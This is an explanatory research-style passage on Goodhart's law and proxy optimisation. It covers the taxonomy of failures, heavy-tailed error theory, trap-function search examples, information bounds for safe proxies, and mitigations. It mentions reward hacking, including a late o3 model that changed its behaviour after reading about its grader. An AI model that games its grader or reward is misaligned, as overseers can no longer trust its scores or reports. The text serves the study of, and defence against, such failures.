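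| Extremal | Selection leaves the range in which the proxy tracked the goal | Each extra 10 cm of leg adds 1 m of travel up to 50 cm, but a 2 m leg snaps and the robot covers 0 m |
| Causal | Changing the proxy does not change the goal that used to accompany it | Walking 10 m wears 1 mm off the feet, but scraping them on the spot wears off 5 mm and covers 0 m |
| Adversarial | Someone with different aims exploits the measure | A bounty on dead cobras pays a breeder for 100 farmed snakes, and no wild cobra dies |

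The regressional effect occurs with any inexact measure, but it is fairly mild because high scorers are still better than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest to correct, because a designer can estimate how much of a high score is luck. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the relationship between the proxy and the true goal can change abruptly. The proxy for fluorescent proteins failed in this way when the search left the range of the proxy's training examples.

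Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give a causal example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If informative answers tend to be long, a learned reward may score long answers higher, and selection then produces longer answers that are no better. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects, because their models were too weak to manipulate the reward deliberately, and they warned that their results might not hold for more capable models. An evolved walker has no aims of its own, so its exploits belong under the other headings. The case of the late version of o3, which changed its behaviour after reading about its grader, is less clear.

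*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful and questions whether the original law was about regressional effects at all.

### How large the errors can become

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the score as the real goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, in which very large values are extremely rare, optimising the score does little harm. If the errors follow a power law, in which such values are much more common, and their distribution has a thicker tail than the goal's, a higher score among the top candidates tends to mean a worse result.

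Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the earlier assumption that the error is independent of the goal. They found a "benign" effect when both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error. The score becomes useless for distinguishing between the top candidates, but the goal keeps rising. For example, if the goal's variance is 4, the error's is 1 and the two are independent, candidates that score above a high threshold reach about 80% of that threshold on the real goal.

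They also give an example of the strong effect, in which the errors follow a power law and tend to be largest where the goal is lowest. With one choice of settings, the goal averages 1 over all candidates, but about 0.0025 among those with a proxy score above 20 and 0.0006 among those above 40.

Exploits can easily produce errors of this kind, such as the impossibly high scores in the circle-packing task.

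### Ranking the goal first does not make it reachable

None of these theories describes how a search gets from one candidate to the next. Skalse and colleagues deliberately make no assumption about this. Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model keeps every candidate that scores above a threshold, and only a footnote mentions that evolution builds new candidates from earlier survivors.

An invented example shows why the path matters. Candidates are strings of five bits, and the search changes one bit at a time, always choosing the change that raises the score most. The real value of a string is 5 if every bit is a one, and otherwise 4 minus the number of ones. Researchers call this a trap function.

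| Number of ones | Real value | Score by ones | Score by zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

If the score is the real value itself, it ranks every string correctly and there is nothing to hack. But the search reaches 11111 from only 6 of the 32 possible starting strings. From the other 26 it reaches 00000 and stalls there, because changing any one bit lowers the score.

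Counting ones ranks many strings wrongly. Going from 00000 to 00001 raises the score from 0 to 1 but lowers the real value from 4 to 3, so this proxy is hackable. Yet it leads the search to the goal from every starting string. Counting zeros is also hackable, and it leads the search just as smoothly to 00000, which has the highest score but not the highest real value.

Whether a score can be hacked therefore depends on how it ranks behaviours. Search stalls when small changes can't reach any behaviour that scores higher. This can happen even when the score ranks the goal highest, as it did in the maze, where the distance score led robots into a dead end. The rocking body was a case of both hacking and stalling.

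The bit strings also show why rewards for intermediate behaviour are risky. If the real value dips between the current behaviour and the goal, a score that rises at every step across the dip must at some point rise while the real value falls. Such a score is hackable by definition, so no score can guide a search across the dip in this way and also be unhackable. In a search that uses only whole-trial totals, potential-based shaping guarantees unhackability but does not provide this guidance.

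A designer can sometimes end a stall by using larger or better-chosen mutations, without changing the score. If each bit of 00000 flips with a probability of one in five, about one child in 3,125 is 11111. This stops working for long strings. With 20 bits and a probability of one in 20, only about one child in 10²⁶ has every bit flipped. Such mutations also do not help when the score ranks an exploit above the goal, because the search may only find the exploit sooner.

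### How much information a safe proxy needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to specify to make a proxy safe for an extremely capable optimiser. They study objectives that judge only outcomes, as a score for objects delivered to a nest does. Their main theorem assumes that:

- the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment
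- the agent then finds the policy that maximises the proxy
- the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other
- which outcomes are good has no bearing on which ones the agent can bring about.

To keep the average real value above a safety threshold, the proxy must then contain at least

D / p

bits of information about the real reward. Here *p* is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. *D* measures how far the threshold is above the value that the agent would achieve by optimising an arbitrary objective. Dividing by *p* reflects the need for alternatives, because most of the good outcomes a designer could name will turn out to be impossible.

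Suppose an arbitrary objective gives a value of 0.01, the threshold is 0.5 and *p* is one in a million. *D* is then about 2.3 bits, so the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or just under 300 kilobytes, which is easy to supply. The requirement becomes prohibitive only with much more extreme figures. For an AI agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. These estimates are informal, and how much the theorem matters in practice depends on them.

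The assumption that outcomes have unrelated values is also very strong. A robot that walks 9.9 metres is nearly as good as one that walks 10, and evolutionary search generally relies on small changes having small effects. A second theorem allows similar outcomes to share a value, but it still treats the values of different groups as unrelated.

Designers also don't usually keep a score unchanged forever. Edmond, for example, repeatedly corrected the glider score. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can usually correct any particular failure once it is known, but argue that there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance. They suggest updating the objective while the agent operates, but leave open when that would be enough.

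They also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' law. Under a mild condition, some proxy combined with some limit on optimisation does better than acting without any information, however little information the designer provides. Stopping a search early is one way to limit optimisation. But the theorem shows only that a suitable limit exists, and finding it would require some measure of the real goal.

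### Bad rankings and serious harm

A wrong ranking may have trivial consequences. A simulated robot that rocks on the spot, for example, only wastes a run. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), Marklund and colleagues point out that hackability does not distinguish such a failure from a disaster. They measure harm on a scale from the world's value if nobody deployed the agent down to its value if its state had nothing to do with human preferences. In their grid-world example these values are about 7.8 and 0, so an agent that achieves 7 has undone about a tenth of the existing benefit. The scale replaces a definition from an early version of their previous paper. They now call that definition problematic because it depended on guessing what an agent with an unrelated goal would do.

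*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that Goodhart's law does not mean every proxy becomes harmful or that stronger optimisation always makes the real result worse. It recommends testing a proxy under the selection pressure it will face, because a correlation between the proxy and the real result among ordinary candidates is only limited evidence about the candidates that selection will produce.

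Designers can also avoid relying on a single proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains policies against a set of plausible rewards that correlate with the real one. In evolutionary search, a designer could similarly rank candidates by their worst result on several scores. An exploit would then have to work on every score, although candidates could still exploit a flaw that all the scores share.
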